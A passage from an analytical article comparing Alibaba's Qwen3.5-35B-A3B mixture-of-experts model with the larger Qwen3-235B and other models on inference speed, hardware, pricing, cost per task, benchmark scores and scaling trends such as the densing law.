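The AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395, a chip whose graphics processor shares memory with the rest of the computer, reads about 256 GB per second. At 8 bits, the 35B model has to read 3 GB per token for its 3 billion active parameters, which limits it to about 85 tokens per second. The dense 27B model has to read 27 GB per token, which limits it to about 9.5. Hardware Corner measured 38.5 tokens per second for the 35B model and 7.2 for the dense model. The 35B model is much faster but reaches only 45 percent of its limit, compared with 76 percent for the dense model. Because it spends so little time reading, the fixed work for each token, such as routing and starting many small calculations, takes up a larger share of its total time.

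The speeds below are for short texts. The laptop figures come from AI-Radar's *Inference Benchmarks*, a second-hand report that doesn't give the number of bits.

| Hardware | Bits | 35B model (tokens per second) | Other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 graphics card, 24 GB | 4 | 111 | Dense 27B: 34 |
| RTX 5090 graphics card, 32 GB | 4 | 165 | Dense 27B: 59 |
| Ryzen AI Max+ 395, shared memory | 8 | 39 | Dense 27B: 7 |
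| MacBook Pro laptop, M3 Max | – | 80 | – |
| MacBook Pro laptop, M5 Max | – | 135 | – |
| Apple M3 Ultra, shared memory | About 4 | 96 | 235B: 28 |

All of these speeds are faster than most people read. Software settings also affect speed. *Verifying Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on RTX 5090* (2026) reports 214 tokens per second for the 35B model, while Hardware Corner measured 165 on the same card.

Only the M3 Ultra row compares the 35B and 235B models directly on one machine. According to oMLX, the 35B model writes 3.4 times as fast, about half the advantage that the active parameters would suggest. It gets the full advantage when reading a prompt, where it is 7.0 times as fast, at 2,751 tokens per second compared with 390. This is because the processor handles many prompt tokens at once, so it reads each parameter once for all of them and spends most of its time on arithmetic. With a 4,000-token prompt,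 the first word appeared after 1.5 seconds with the 35B model and 10.5 seconds with the 235B model.

Longer texts widen the gap in writing speed. Between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens of text, the 35B model slowed by 20 percent in another oMLX test, while the 235B model slowed by 34 percent in oMLX's *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507*. The 235B model's greater slowdown is expected, given its larger cache.

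The nearest single-user figures for data-centre cards are for the older Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has the same number of active parameters as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. *What Broke & Why* gives its speed as about 155 tokens per second on one H100 card at 8 bits, compared with 46 for the dense Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-235B-A22B doesn't fit on one H100 at 8 bits, because its weights need three times the card's 80 GB.

The newer layout isn't always faster in practice. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested batches of eight long prompts and found that the dense Qwen3-8B processed them 2.7 to 5.2 times as fast as the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B. The hybrid should be faster based on the number of operations, but the software may handle ordinary attention better than Gated DeltaNet. Qwen3-8B's throughput also nearly doubled as the prompts grew from 8,000 to 28,000 tokens, although longer prompts take more work per token.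 The software may have been reusing repeated text, in which case the real gap is smaller.

### Many users at once

A company serving many people combines their requests and computes the next token for all of them in one step. It then reads each parameter once per step instead of once per user. In a mixture-of-experts model, however, different requests need different experts. If *B* requests choose independently and at random, the share of experts in use is

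1 − (1 − *k*/*E*)^*B*,

where *k* is the number of experts each token uses and *E* the number available. The table combines this formula with the two models' total and active parameters.

| Requests per step | Experts in use, 35B model | Experts in use, 235B model | Parameters read, 35B model (billions) | Parameters read, 235B model (billions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 6% | 3 | 22 | 7.3 |
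| 4 | 12% | 23% | 6 | 59 | 10.1 |
| 32 | 64% | 87% | 23 | 206 | 8.9 |
| 128 | 98% | 100% | 34 | 235 | 6.8 |

With a few requests at once, the 35B model's advantage grows because its experts are smaller and more numerous. The M3 Ultra tests are consistent with this: the 35B model's lead in writing speed rose from 3.4 times with one request to 4.4 times with four. With many requests, both models read nearly all their parameters at every step, so memory traffic depends more on total size than on active size. At that point the 35B model reads more than the dense 27B model, although it needs only about a ninth of the arithmetic.

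The memory left after loading the weights also limits how many requests a machine can handle at once. Eight H100 cards have 640 GB. By Yang and Armour's figures, the 8-bit weights take up about 236 GB for the 235B model and 37 GB for a same-sized successor to the 35B model. One copy of the 235B model would leave room to cache about 2 million tokens of users' text, compared with about 17 million for eight copies of the 35B model, one per card.

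Sharing hardware among many requests greatly lowers the cost per token. When Yang and Armour ran seven configurations of other models with one request at a time, throughput was an eleventh of its full-load level and each token took 6.6 times as much energy. For one hardware setup running the Qwen3.5 flagship, SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Qwen3.5* reports 15,815 tokens per second per card, with each user receiving 50 tokens per second.

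Alibaba's own throughput figures are also for the flagship, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. SemiAnalysis lists its decoding throughput as 3.5 times that of the 235B model with 32,000 tokens of text and 7.2 times with 256,000. Its 17 billion active parameters are not many fewer than the 235B model's 22 billion, so most of that gain probably comes from the smaller cache and other changes. The 35B model should do better still, but Alibaba's launch post for the flagship includes no measurement of it.

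### Why prices hide the difference

Artificial Analysis lists the 35B model at $0.25 per million input tokens and $2.00 per million output tokens on Alibaba's service. It lists the 235B Thinking model at $0.23 and $2.30. Those figures are medians across providers, but only one provider is left. For a typical mixture of new input, repeated input and output, both models cost $0.42 per million tokens.

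Other price lists show a larger gap. In mainland China, Alibaba Cloud charges much less for the 35B model, and its *Model inference pricing* lists the hosted Flash version for even less. Its *AI PaaS billing rules* gives a price for the 235B Instruct model. OpenRouter's *Qwen: Qwen3.5-35B-A3B* lists six providers of the 35B model on its marketplace, and the hosting company Doubleword sells it more cheaply to customers who can wait.

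| Seller | Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median provider | 235B Thinking | $0.23 | $2.30 |
| Alibaba, international | 35B model | $0.25 | $2.00 |
| OpenRouter, December 2026 | 35B model | $0.065 to $0.24 | $0.75 to $1.80 |
| Doubleword, immediate | 35B model | $0.25 | $2.00 |
| Doubleword, delayed | 35B model | $0.05 | $0.20 |
| Alibaba, China | 235B Instruct | 2 yuan | 8 yuan |
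| Alibaba, China | 35B model | 0.4 yuan | 3.2 yuan |
| Alibaba, China | Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.2 yuan | 2 yuan |

At Alibaba's Chinese prices, the 35B model costs a fifth as much as the 235B Instruct model for input and two-fifths as much for output. But Alibaba charges 4.6 times as much for the same 35B model in Singapore as in Beijing, and Doubleword charges ten times as much for immediate output as for delayed output. Neither difference is due to the number of parameters. Prices also depend on competition, discounts and how much a seller wants to attract customers.

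The cost per token depends heavily on how busy the hardware is, so an underused service running a small model can easily cost more per token than a busy one running a large model. Marie rents a processor of about the H100's class for $1.49 an hour. At 155 tokens per second for one user, as with Qwen3-30B-A3B, it would produce 558,000 tokens an hour at a cost of roughly $2.67 per million, which is above Alibaba's international price. If sharing the processor among users raised throughput elevenfold, the cost would fall to about $0.24 per million, far below Alibaba's price.

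### The cost of a finished task

Customers pay for tokens but want finished work, so a useful comparison includes the number of tokens and the chance of success:

cost per finished task = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / success rate.

Suppose a task has 10,000 input tokens and the 35B model writes 10,000 tokens. Based on their output on Artificial Analysis' early 2026 index, the 235B Thinking model would write about 6,300. At Artificial Analysis' prices, one attempt costs:

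- 35B model: 10,000 × $0.25/million + 10,000 × $2.00/million = 2.25 cents
- 235B Thinking: 10,000 × $0.23/million + 6,300 × $2.30/million = 1.68 cents

An attempt with the 35B model costs a third more than one with the 235B model, even though it needs only about a sixth of the computation, not counting attention. The provider that handles 57 percent of the 35B model's OpenRouter traffic charges $0.14 per million input tokens and $1.00 per million output tokens. At those prices, an attempt would cost 1.14 cents, a third less than with the 235B model.

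The success rate can reverse the order again. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench Hard, the 35B model succeeded 26.5 percent of the time and the 235B Thinking model 13.6 percent. If each attempt used the token counts above, a solved task would cost 8.5 cents with the 35B model at Alibaba's price and 12.3 cents with the 235B model. On the long documents of AA-LCR, where the 235B model did slightly better, it would also be cheaper per right answer. (Dividing by the success rate assumes that the user can recognise a failure and try again at no extra cost, which is realistic for code with tests but less so for a legal summary.)

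Someone who already owns a suitable graphics card pays only for electricity to run the 35B model, and can let it generate as much reasoning as they are willing to wait for. The 235B model won't run on the same hardware.

### Evidence of use

LM Studio, a program for running models on personal computers, had counted about 790,000 downloads of the 35B model by June 2026. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, the page for Intel's *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-int4-AutoRound* showed 258 compressed versions by late May. That many compressed versions usually means people want to run the model on small machines.

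Download counts don't measure how many people use a model. One person may download several versions and use none of them, while a company may download a model once and serve thousands of customers. Compressed versions also don't show that developers have adapted the model to new jobs, as fine-tuned versions would. And a small model would attract more home users than a 235B model even if it were clearly worse, because their computers can run it.

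Hosting companies' decisions are better evidence of whether the 35B model is replacing the 235B one. Doubleword told its customers that the 35B model gives higher quality than Qwen3-235B, previously its largest model, "at a fraction of the cost", though it was advertising a new product and cited Alibaba's benchmarks. Artificial Analysis counts five providers for the 35B model and one for the 235B Thinking model, but the 235B model is seven months older and hosts tend to drop old models. Artificial Analysis now marks both as deprecated and suggests replacing the 235B Thinking model with the 397B flagship, and the 35B model with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model of the same size.

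## Comparisons across model sizes and generations

The 35B and 235B models differ in both size and generation. Other Qwen models help separate the two effects, because some match the 35B model in generation and others match it in size.

### What size still buys

LLM Stats' *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B vs Qwen3.5-35B-A3B Comparison* (2026) puts the 397B flagship ahead of the 35B model on 31 of 32 text tests. On the exception, Humanity's Last Exam, the 35B model scored 47.4 with tools, while the flagship's 28.7 is almost certainly a score without them. The 35B model scored 22.4 without tools, so in a like-for-like comparison the flagship leads on all 32 tests, by an average of 6 points.

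The flagship's lead is largest on tasks with many steps. It scored 49.7 to the 35B model's 31.9 on the simulated errands of VITA-Bench, 74.0 to 57.1 on the web-search test WideSearch, and 52.5 to 40.5 on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. It led by only 0.7 points on the short instructions of IFEval.

The other medium-sized Qwen3.5 models also do better than the 35B model. On the 37 text tests in Qwen's model card, the dense 27B model scores higher on 31 and ties on one, and the 122B model scores higher on 36. Their leads are modest, averaging 2.1 and 2.6 points when the CodeForces ratings are excluded. The 27B model also scores higher on 31 of the 45 image and video tests. It has fewer total parameters than the 35B model, but it uses all of them on every token, which takes about nine times the computation and presumably explains its advantage.

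The flagship also allows a rough estimate of how much generation and size each contribute. It is fairly close in size to the 235B text model, with more total parameters and fewer active ones, but is about seven months newer. It is from the same generation as the 35B model but is far larger. All three models have scores on 26 text tests.

| Comparison | Main difference | Average gain, 26 tests | Average gain, 22 tests |
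|---|---|---|---|
| From the 235B model to the flagship | Generation | +9.3 | +7.0 |
| From the 35B model to the flagship | Size | +5.5 | +5.4 |

The last column leaves out TAU2-Bench, IFBench, BFCL-V4 and MultiChallenge, the four tests that account for most of the 35B model's lead over the 235B model. Without these tests, the change of generation still produced a slightly larger gain than an elevenfold increase in total parameters. On the four knowledge tests, the larger size produced the larger average gain, 3.5 points compared with 2.7 from the newer generation.

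These figures support the press's reading that better training matters more than size, but only for this particular change in generation and size, and only on these tests. A new generation may also be trained with much more computation. If the 35B model learned from the flagship through distillation, its scores partly reflect the benefit of a large model, so the comparison understates the value of size.

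### The square-root rule

A common rule of thumb says that a mixture-of-experts model performs about as well as a dense model of size √(total × active):

- 35B model: √(35 × 3) ≈ 10 billion
- 122B model: √(122 × 10) ≈ 35 billion
- 235B model: √(235 × 22) ≈ 72 billion
- 397B flagship: √(397 × 17) ≈ 82 billion

The dense 27B model should therefore score between the 35B and 122B models, and closer to the 122B one. On a logarithmic scale of size, the rule places it 79 percent of the way from the 35B model to the 122B model, and its average score on the text tests falls 80 percent of the way between theirs. The match is partly luck, because the 27B and 122B models are only half a point apart on average and each scores higher than the other on many tests.

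The rule does worse at predicting the absolute level. If the 35B model performed like a dense model with 10 billion parameters, it should barely beat the dense 9B sibling. On MMLU-Pro, however, the 9B model scored 82.5, the 35B model 85.3 and the 27B model 86.1. If scores rise with the logarithm of size, the 35B model matches a dense model of

9 × (27/9)^((85.3 − 82.5)/(86.1 − 82.5)) ≈ 21 billion parameters,

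which is twice the rule's estimate. On the factual questions of AA-Omniscience, it is level with the 27B model itself. Total parameters seem to count for more than the rule allows, at least on tests that need knowledge.

Experiments on small models suggest that no fixed formula can work. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) sums up the earlier research as agreeing only that total parameters, active parameters or both matter most. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) reports more than 280 experiments with models of up to 5 billion parameters. Another version of the work, *Joint Scaling Laws for Mixture of Experts*, gives the resulting formula for the final training loss:

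*L* = *aE*^*δ* × *N*^(*α* + *γ* ln *E*) + *bE*^*ω* × *D*^(*β* + *ζ* ln *E*) + *c*.

Here *N* is the number of active parameters, *D* the amount of training data, and *E* an adjusted count of the experts. The constant *c* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. Because *E* appears in the exponents of *N* and *D*, the benefit of adding experts depends on the number of active parameters and the amount of training data. The square-root rule does not include training data.

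The same experiments contradict another consequence of the rule, that a dense model always beats a mixture-of-experts model of equal total size. They showed that mixture-of-experts models can make better use of memory than dense ones. One likely reason is that they need less compute per training token, so they can train on more tokens with the same total compute.

Qwen3-235B-A22B is about seven times as large as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, whether one counts total parameters, active parameters or the square root of their product, because both models activate about 9 percent of their parameters.

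### Four models of about the same size

Alibaba has released a model with about 3 billion active parameters in each recent generation. The table includes only tests with scores for at least two of these models.

| Model | Released | Total parameters (billions) | MMLU-Pro | NL2Repo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 | July 2025 | 30.5 | 80.9 | – |
| 35B model | February 2026 | 35 | 85.3 | 20.5 |
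| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | April 2026 | 35 | 85.2 | 29.4 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | December 2026 | 57, counting all parts | – | 51.7 |

NL2Repo tests whether a model can build a whole software project from a description. The scores rise steeply, but Alibaba may have run the test differently for Qwen4, as it sometimes does between releases. For example, Alibaba's SWE-bench Verified score for the dense 27B model rose from 72.4 in February to 75.0 in April, although the model had not changed.

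The comparison between Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is the cleanest of the three because the models are the same size and Alibaba Cloud published both models' scores in one table. Qwen3.6 scores higher on 21 of the 29 text tests, lower on seven and the same on one.

| Category | Tests | Average change from the 35B model to Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 9 | +7.4 |
| Other agent tasks | 7 | +2.5 |
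| Science, mathematics and contest programming | 8 | +2.1 |
| Knowledge | 4 | +0.3 |

The table leaves out QwenWebBench, which uses ratings. A large part of the coding gain comes from SkillsBench, where the score rose from 4.4 to 28.7. The older score is so low that the 35B model may have had trouble with the testing software. Without SkillsBench, the average gain is still 5.3 points.

Within two months, Alibaba made a model of the same size, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, that is much better at software work but hardly better on tests of knowledge. The new model also nearly matches the previous release's dense model, Qwen3.5-27B. It beats the 27B model on twelve of the 29 tests in this table, up from five for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

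The image tests help explain some of the 35B model's losses to the older 235B vision model. Qwen3.6 scored 92.0 on RefCOCO and 50.8 on ODinW-13, two tests of locating objects, while the 235B vision model had scored 91.1 and 43.2. It also moved ahead on CC-OCR and drew level on EmbSpatialBench. A lack of parameters can't have caused the 35B model's losses on those four tests, since a model of the same size has made them up. Qwen3.6 remains behind on RefSpatialBench, MVBench and the factual questions of SimpleVQA. (Alibaba's table has no score for SUN RGB-D, the eighth loss.)

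The text results are similar. Qwen3.6 overtook the 235B Thinking model on LiveCodeBench's contest problems, scoring 80.4 to 75.1. But it still trails by 0.2 to 2.1 points on SuperGPQA, MMLU-Redux and C-Eval, the three knowledge tests on which Qwen3.5-35B-A3B also scored lower than the 235B model.

### What the 35B in Qwen4's name leaves out

Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December 2026. The Chinese technology site Zhidongxi reports in *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) that the language model has 35 billion parameters, and that the release also contains 20 billion parameters of n-gram embeddings and 2 billion for predicting several tokens at once. Qwen's download page lists the total of 57 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the files take up about 114 gigabytes, compared with 70 for the 35B language model alone.

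N-gram embeddings give short sequences of tokens, such as "New York", their own lists of numbers, as single tokens already have. Each token uses only a few entries from the table of these lists, so the table adds very little computation and can sit in slower storage. A 3-bit version of Qwen4 needs 18 gigabytes of memory and another 20 on a solid-state drive. Qwen4 therefore places about the same demands on a graphics card as an ordinary 35B model, but it can store more information.

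The active parameter count is also uncertain. The name suggests 3 billion, while oaoage's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026), a Japanese news page, gives about 3.8 billion. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka warns that companies don't all count active parameters the same way, and that readers should check whether a count includes embeddings, shared experts and the output layer.

In Alibaba's own tests, Qwen4 beats the dense Qwen3.8-27B on ten of twelve benchmarks and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model in the 100-billion-parameter class, on six. It leads Flash-Next 61.8 to 58.7 on the software test DeepSWE and 47.4 to 34.8 on a medical reasoning test, but trails it 16.1 to 27.1 on FrontierCode, another software test, and also trails on GPQA. The smaller, newer model is better at some things and clearly worse at others, as with the 35B and 235B models.

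Qwen4 scored 25 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, and Qwen3.8-27B scored 20. Each index task cost $0.55 with Qwen4, about a sixth as much as with Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 19 in October, but Artificial Analysis revises the index too often for that score to be safely compared with Qwen4's. Qwen4 also has a new architecture and 22 billion more parameters, so its gains can't be credited to training alone.

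### Models of similar size from other makers

Google's Gemma 4 family includes a model unusually close in size to the 35B model, with 26 billion total and 4 billion active parameters. The square-root rule gives both an effective size of about 10 billion parameters. In Alibaba Cloud's April table, the 35B model beats this Gemma model on 23 of 29 text tests and the dense Gemma 4 31B on 20.

| Test | 35B model | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Gemma 4 31B |
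|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 70.0 | 17.4 | 52.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 40.5 | 34.2 | 42.9 |
| QwenWebBench (web design, rating) | 978 | 1178 | 1197 |
| VITA-Bench (simulated errands) | 29.1 | 36.9 | 43.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 85.3 | 82.6 | 85.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 84.2 | 82.3 | 84.3 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 90.2 | 82.5 | 82.6 |

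Alibaba ran the SWE-bench tests with its own internal agent software, which may suit its models better than it suits Google's. The 35B model leads the smaller Gemma model by 52.6 points on SWE-bench but by only 6.3 on Terminal-Bench 2, where Alibaba used a publicly available set-up. The true difference in coding ability is probably closer to the Terminal-Bench 2 figure. The 35B model and the dense Gemma model score almost the same on knowledge and science in English.

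Google's models are well ahead on web design, even though Alibaba designed that test. Arena users likewise rated an open Google DeepMind model from April 2026 far above Qwen3.5-Flash on coding questions. Alibaba also improved on web design with Qwen3.6, which scored 1397. By the usual rating formula, that score means the AI judge would prefer Qwen3.6's designs to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's about eleven times out of twelve.

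Dense models also outperform sparse ones in a second family, Gemma. The dense 31B model uses about eight times as many parameters per token as the 26B model, and it does better on 23 of the 29 tests.

By late 2026 several companies were producing strong models of this size. Zhidongxi lists both Inkling 2 Mini, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab released on 21 November, and Nanbeige4.3-33B at 20 points on Artificial Analysis' index, the same score as Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen4 overtook all three within two weeks of Inkling's release. A lead among small open models evidently doesn't last long, and other companies can match Alibaba at this size.

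### The trend in skill per parameter

A model with a seventh of the parameters catching up in less than a year sounds exceptional, but it is close to the earlier trend. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters,

where the effective parameters are the number that a standard reference model would need for the same score. A 10-billion-parameter model that performs like a 20-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

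"Densing Law of LLMs" defines a model's effective size as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its test score. Training a reference model of every size wasn't possible, so the paper estimates the reference scores in two steps. It first uses six small models, trained for the purpose and ranging from 5 million to 828 million parameters, to fit a curve for how prediction error falls with size and training data. It then uses larger open models to fit a second curve that relates prediction error to test scores. A model's effective size is found by using the second curve to convert its score to a prediction error, and the first to convert that error to a number of parameters.

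Across 29 open base models and five popular benchmarks, the highest density grew exponentially:

ln(*ρ*) = *At* + *B*, with *A* ≈ 0.007 per day.

The doubling time is therefore ln 2 / 0.007 ≈ 99 days, or about 3.3 months. Alibaba released the original 235B model in April 2025, ten months before the 35B model. Over ten months, the trend predicts that a model with equal performance can be 2^(10/3.3) ≈ 8 times smaller, and the 35B model is about 7 times smaller. The trend concerns base models, and the base versions of these two models seem to perform about equally. If we count from the July revision instead, the trend predicts a factor of only 4.4, so the 35B model would be somewhat smaller than predicted.

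Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their estimated growth rate depends on the benchmarks and reference models. They also project from models with less than a billion parameters to much larger ones. The benchmarks were public, so some of the measured progress could come from models having trained on the test questions. The reference size is calculated for one trillion training tokens, so training a model on 36 trillion raises its density even if its maker's methods are no better.

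Measuring progress in methods alone would require knowing how much less training computation a newer model needs for the same result. This cannot be determined here because Alibaba has not disclosed the 35B model's training data. If both models were trained on the same amount of data, the newer one would have needed about one-seventh of the computation. The saving would be smaller if Alibaba used extra data to make up for the model's smaller size.

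The main criticism of the densing law concerns factual knowledge. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) accepts that methods have improved reasoning and instruction following at a given model size, but argues that facts can't be compressed into fewer parameters in the same way. He wrote 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity, on topics such as the founding year of a little-known museum or the research field of a rarely cited computer scientist. Across 100 open models with known release dates, the share of correct answers at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The densing law predicts a rise of 1.29 points a month.

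Li's method may exaggerate how much size matters. He dropped any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right. If the more capable models were mostly the larger ones, this would favor questions on which size matters. His result is also an average, and individual makers can beat it. On AA-Omniscience, for example, the 35B model improved on Alibaba's old 30B model by more than the small difference in size would explain. Still, his distinction between skills and facts fits the Qwen results well, including those for Qwen3.6, which improved a lot at coding while its knowledge barely changed.

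### From the frontier to a home computer

Epoch AI measures the same progress as the delay between when any model first reaches a score and when a model that fits on one gaming graphics card does. In August 2025 it put this delay at 6 to 12 months. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the delay was 6 or 7 months on GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Artificial Analysis' index, but 12 months on LMArena (now Arena), which ranks models by human votes.

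Epoch AI adds that benchmark tuning could make the delay longer in ordinary use, and the larger gap in human votes is consistent with that. Better hardware also helped, since the newest card in the study could hold models of about 40 billion parameters, while an earlier one could hold only about 28 billion.

The 35B model fits this estimate reasonably well. On Epoch AI's own capabilities index, Qwen3.5-Flash scores 6 points below OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out more than six months earlier.

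People who can't or don't want to send their data to a large company's servers gain the most. A hospital can keep patient records on its own machines, and a student with a gaming computer can run as many experiments as time allows. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* argues that models on personal computers are within reach of billions of people, and that AI companies can't keep a market advantage for long at any fixed level of ability. They have to keep improving their models or compete on other services. For the same reason, a government that restricts access to the strongest models can't assume that their abilities will stay out of reach for long.

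Alibaba also gains, because free weights attract developers to its models and it sells access to the same models by the token. Zhidongxi reports that Alibaba will offer Qwen4-35B-A3B on chips from its subsidiary T-Head.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Small open models lag behind the largest open models, which in turn lag behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the second gap at about three months (*Open-weight models*). In May 2026, it estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on its index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

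*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. However, private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured service can lower the scores.

Some observers expected the gap between open and closed models to have closed by now. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended a linear trend in the gap on one benchmark, which reached zero on that date. The post also cast doubt on this forecast and repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks. The date has passed, and the best open models are still behind the best closed ones.

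### Do small models need large ones?

If good small models need large ones to learn from, progress in small open models depends on someone continuing to build large models and give others access to them. Alibaba's release order is weak evidence that small models need large ones. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B came out shortly after a flagship, and Qwen4-35B-A3B came out 18 days after Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. That order would also make sense for marketing reasons.

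Xiao and colleagues found that models made by pruning or distilling a larger one usually had a lower density than the original, so distilling from a large model doesn't guarantee an efficient small one. But Xiao and colleagues compared models from 2024 or earlier, and companies now combine distillation with far more data and reinforcement learning.

The 801-30B-A3B model, which outscored Alibaba's old 30B model, is the best evidence that a maker doesn't need a large model of its own. But its developers still used large open-weight models from other companies to write some of the training data.

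So it matters whether companies keep releasing their largest models. Alibaba released the weights of the Qwen3.5 flagship, but Qwen4-Max is proprietary, according to TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026). Outsiders can still train their models on a closed model's answers if its owner allows it, but they can't run it on their own machines to produce training data at cost, or freely read its probabilities for every token. Alibaba can do both, which could give its small models an advantage over those from companies that depend on open-weight teacher models.
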